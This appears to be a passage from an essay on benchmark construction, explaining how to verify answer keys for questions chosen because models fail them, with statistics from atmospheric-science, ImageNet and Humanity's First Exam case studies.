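To find out whether a key is right, someone can derive the answer again without seeing it. HLE-Verified used two separate teams of specialists to propose corrections. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, did much of the work with models. They took 436 problems in atmospheric science from 13 textbooks and proceeded as follows:

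1. A model that couldn't see the answer wrote a program to compute it.
2. Models from three different developers had to agree on every part of the answer.
3. If the textbook printed an answer, the result had to match it. A disagreement could reveal a misprint in the book, which the researchers corrected and recorded.
4. An expert derived the answer again before the researchers accepted it as the key.

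The models' later results show why agreement among models isn't enough to confirm a key. The researchers tested nine models, most of them with reasoning both on and off, three times each. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 of the 48 runs gave the same wrong value, so a majority vote would have replaced a correct key with a wrong one. On another, about the density of water vapour, 21 runs left out the same factor.

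Requiring agreement also removes hard problems. Where the textbook had no printed answer, a problem could enter the benchmark only if the models could solve it, which may partly explain why the best model scored 97.6%. If an author keeps only questions that models fail, the models' agreement can't confirm the keys, because the questions were accepted only when the models disagreed with the keys.

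Ran and colleagues also audited another benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench, whose multiple-choice questions come from 67 templates. They marked a template as faulty only if two models judged it faulty and two others, solving it without the key, either agreed on an answer that differed from the key or disagreed with each other. This flagged 21 templates, but two had correct keys in a different unit, leaving 19. Some of the 19 may also be sound, since the models could have shared a mistake, as they did on the gravity problem.

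When Ran and colleagues removed the 19 templates, the models' scores rose by 6 to 18 points if they had to compute an answer, but by only 2 to 6 points if they could choose from the options. The models' responses suggest this is because a model often chose the nearest option when the value it computed wasn't listed, and that option could be the wrong key. Any check that starts with the models' failures can therefore miss wrong keys in multiple-choice questions.

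A verified problem can also be the starting point for a harder one. Ran and colleagues made 67 "trap" problems by changing one condition so that the usual method no longer works. For each trap, they computed the right answer and the wrong answer that the usual method would give, and the two always differed by at least 13%. If a model returns the predicted wrong answer, that is good evidence that the model made a mistake and the key is right. An ordinary failure doesn't provide this evidence. The models failed between 3% and 36% of the traps whose original problems they could solve. But Ran and colleagues accepted a trap only if a strong model could solve it, so this method also leaves out the hardest problems.

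### Checking the survivors

In the running example, one specialist solves the surviving questions for $200 each, catches every defect and loses no sound question. Each sound question would then cost $250 if the screening model solves 80% of sound drafts, $400 if it solves 95% and $1,200 if it solves 99%, because the specialist spends a larger share of the time on defective questions. Paying authors only for model errors that others confirm, as Adversarial NLI did, gives them a reason to submit fewer defective questions.

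Guo tested on ImageNet whether much difficulty remains after such a check, keeping only survivors for which both relabellings confirmed that the photograph showed its labelled object and no other. The accuracies below are averages for 36 models that were not used in the screening.

| Screen | Survivors | Accuracy on survivors | Verified photographs | Accuracy on verified photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
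| At least 40 of 66 models fail | 7,303 | 28% | 694 | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 models fail | 5,735 | 22% | 444 | 44% |
| All 66 models fail | 1,892 | 7% | 41 | 25% |

A set can stay hard after its wrong labels are removed. On the 444 photographs verified after the middle screen, the models' accuracy was twice as high as on all the survivors, but still far below their 79% on the whole validation set. The best model reached 70%. The result was almost the same on ImageNet-V2, where accuracy rose from 23% on the survivors to 45% on 265 verified photographs.

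Only part of the increase came from removing wrong labels, because the rule also removed correctly labelled photographs that showed several objects. About 58% of the photographs that survived the middle screen were correctly labelled, but only 8% passed the check. A benchmark that accepted several right answers per photograph could keep many more photographs.

The strictest screen left 41 verified photographs. With so few, a score of 25% has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, compared with about 2.4 points for a score of 44% on the 444 photographs. A looser screen is more useful if the author plans to verify the photographs that pass it. Verification can also change which model looks best. Some of the 36 models moved as many as 8 places in the ranking between all the photographs that passed the middle screen and the verified ones among them.

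### Choosing questions that people find easy

Answer keys are much easier to verify if ordinary people can answer the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for questions that most people can solve but models sometimes get wrong, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The failure screen was lenient. Five models tried each question four times, and the question was kept if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. If the attempts are independent, a sound question that models solve 90% of the time has an 88% chance of being kept, so a question with a wrong key is only slightly more likely to survive. The difference is larger for easier questions, because a sound question that models solve 99% of the time has only an 18% chance of being kept.

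The authors also wrote four variants of each question, and each of these had to make at least one model fail. The resulting 315 families of five then went through two checks:

- Four people answered the original question in each family without a calculator, the web or AI. Three of them had to get it right, which left 251 families.
- An audit removed another 115 families because of ambiguous wording, wrong keys, grading problems or variants that had changed the task.

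The final exam has 136 families of four, or 544 questions.

The test with people is very effective at catching a wrong key that few people would give as their answer. If each person has a 5% chance of matching the key, the chance that at least three of four do is about 0.05%. The test is also quick, with the median question taking a minute and a half. But it discards sound questions that people answer carelessly. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to human mistakes and the other four to the question or its key.

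The audit then removed 46% of the remaining families, which is surprising given that result. One likely reason is that people had answered only the original questions, not the variants. Kelly and colleagues don't say how many families the audit removed for each kind of fault.

The finished exam still separates the models. The top five answer 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they pass only 80 to 92% of the question families, where passing requires a correct answer on all 16 attempts, four at each question.

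Most of the failures also seem to be real. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed failures by all 18 tested models and considered only 3% of the answers marked wrong to be correct or defensible. But it was judging some of its own answers, and the 3% figure mainly reflects weaker models, since the top five produced only about 9% of the failures. If all 18 models failed the doubtful questions equally often, those questions would account for roughly 9% of the top five's failures.

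In one family, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three questions in the family only 11 times altogether. Kelly and colleagues say that the family passed their audit, so the variant may simply be harder. Asking a few people to answer it would be a quick check.

This approach works only for things that people do easily. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and the method can't produce questions on research mathematics. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, applies a similar idea and argues that benchmark designers should establish whether people can solve the questions independently of how models perform. If questions are accepted without regard to model performance, selection for model failures can't raise the share of wrong keys. But then there is no guarantee that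 the questions will be hard for models.
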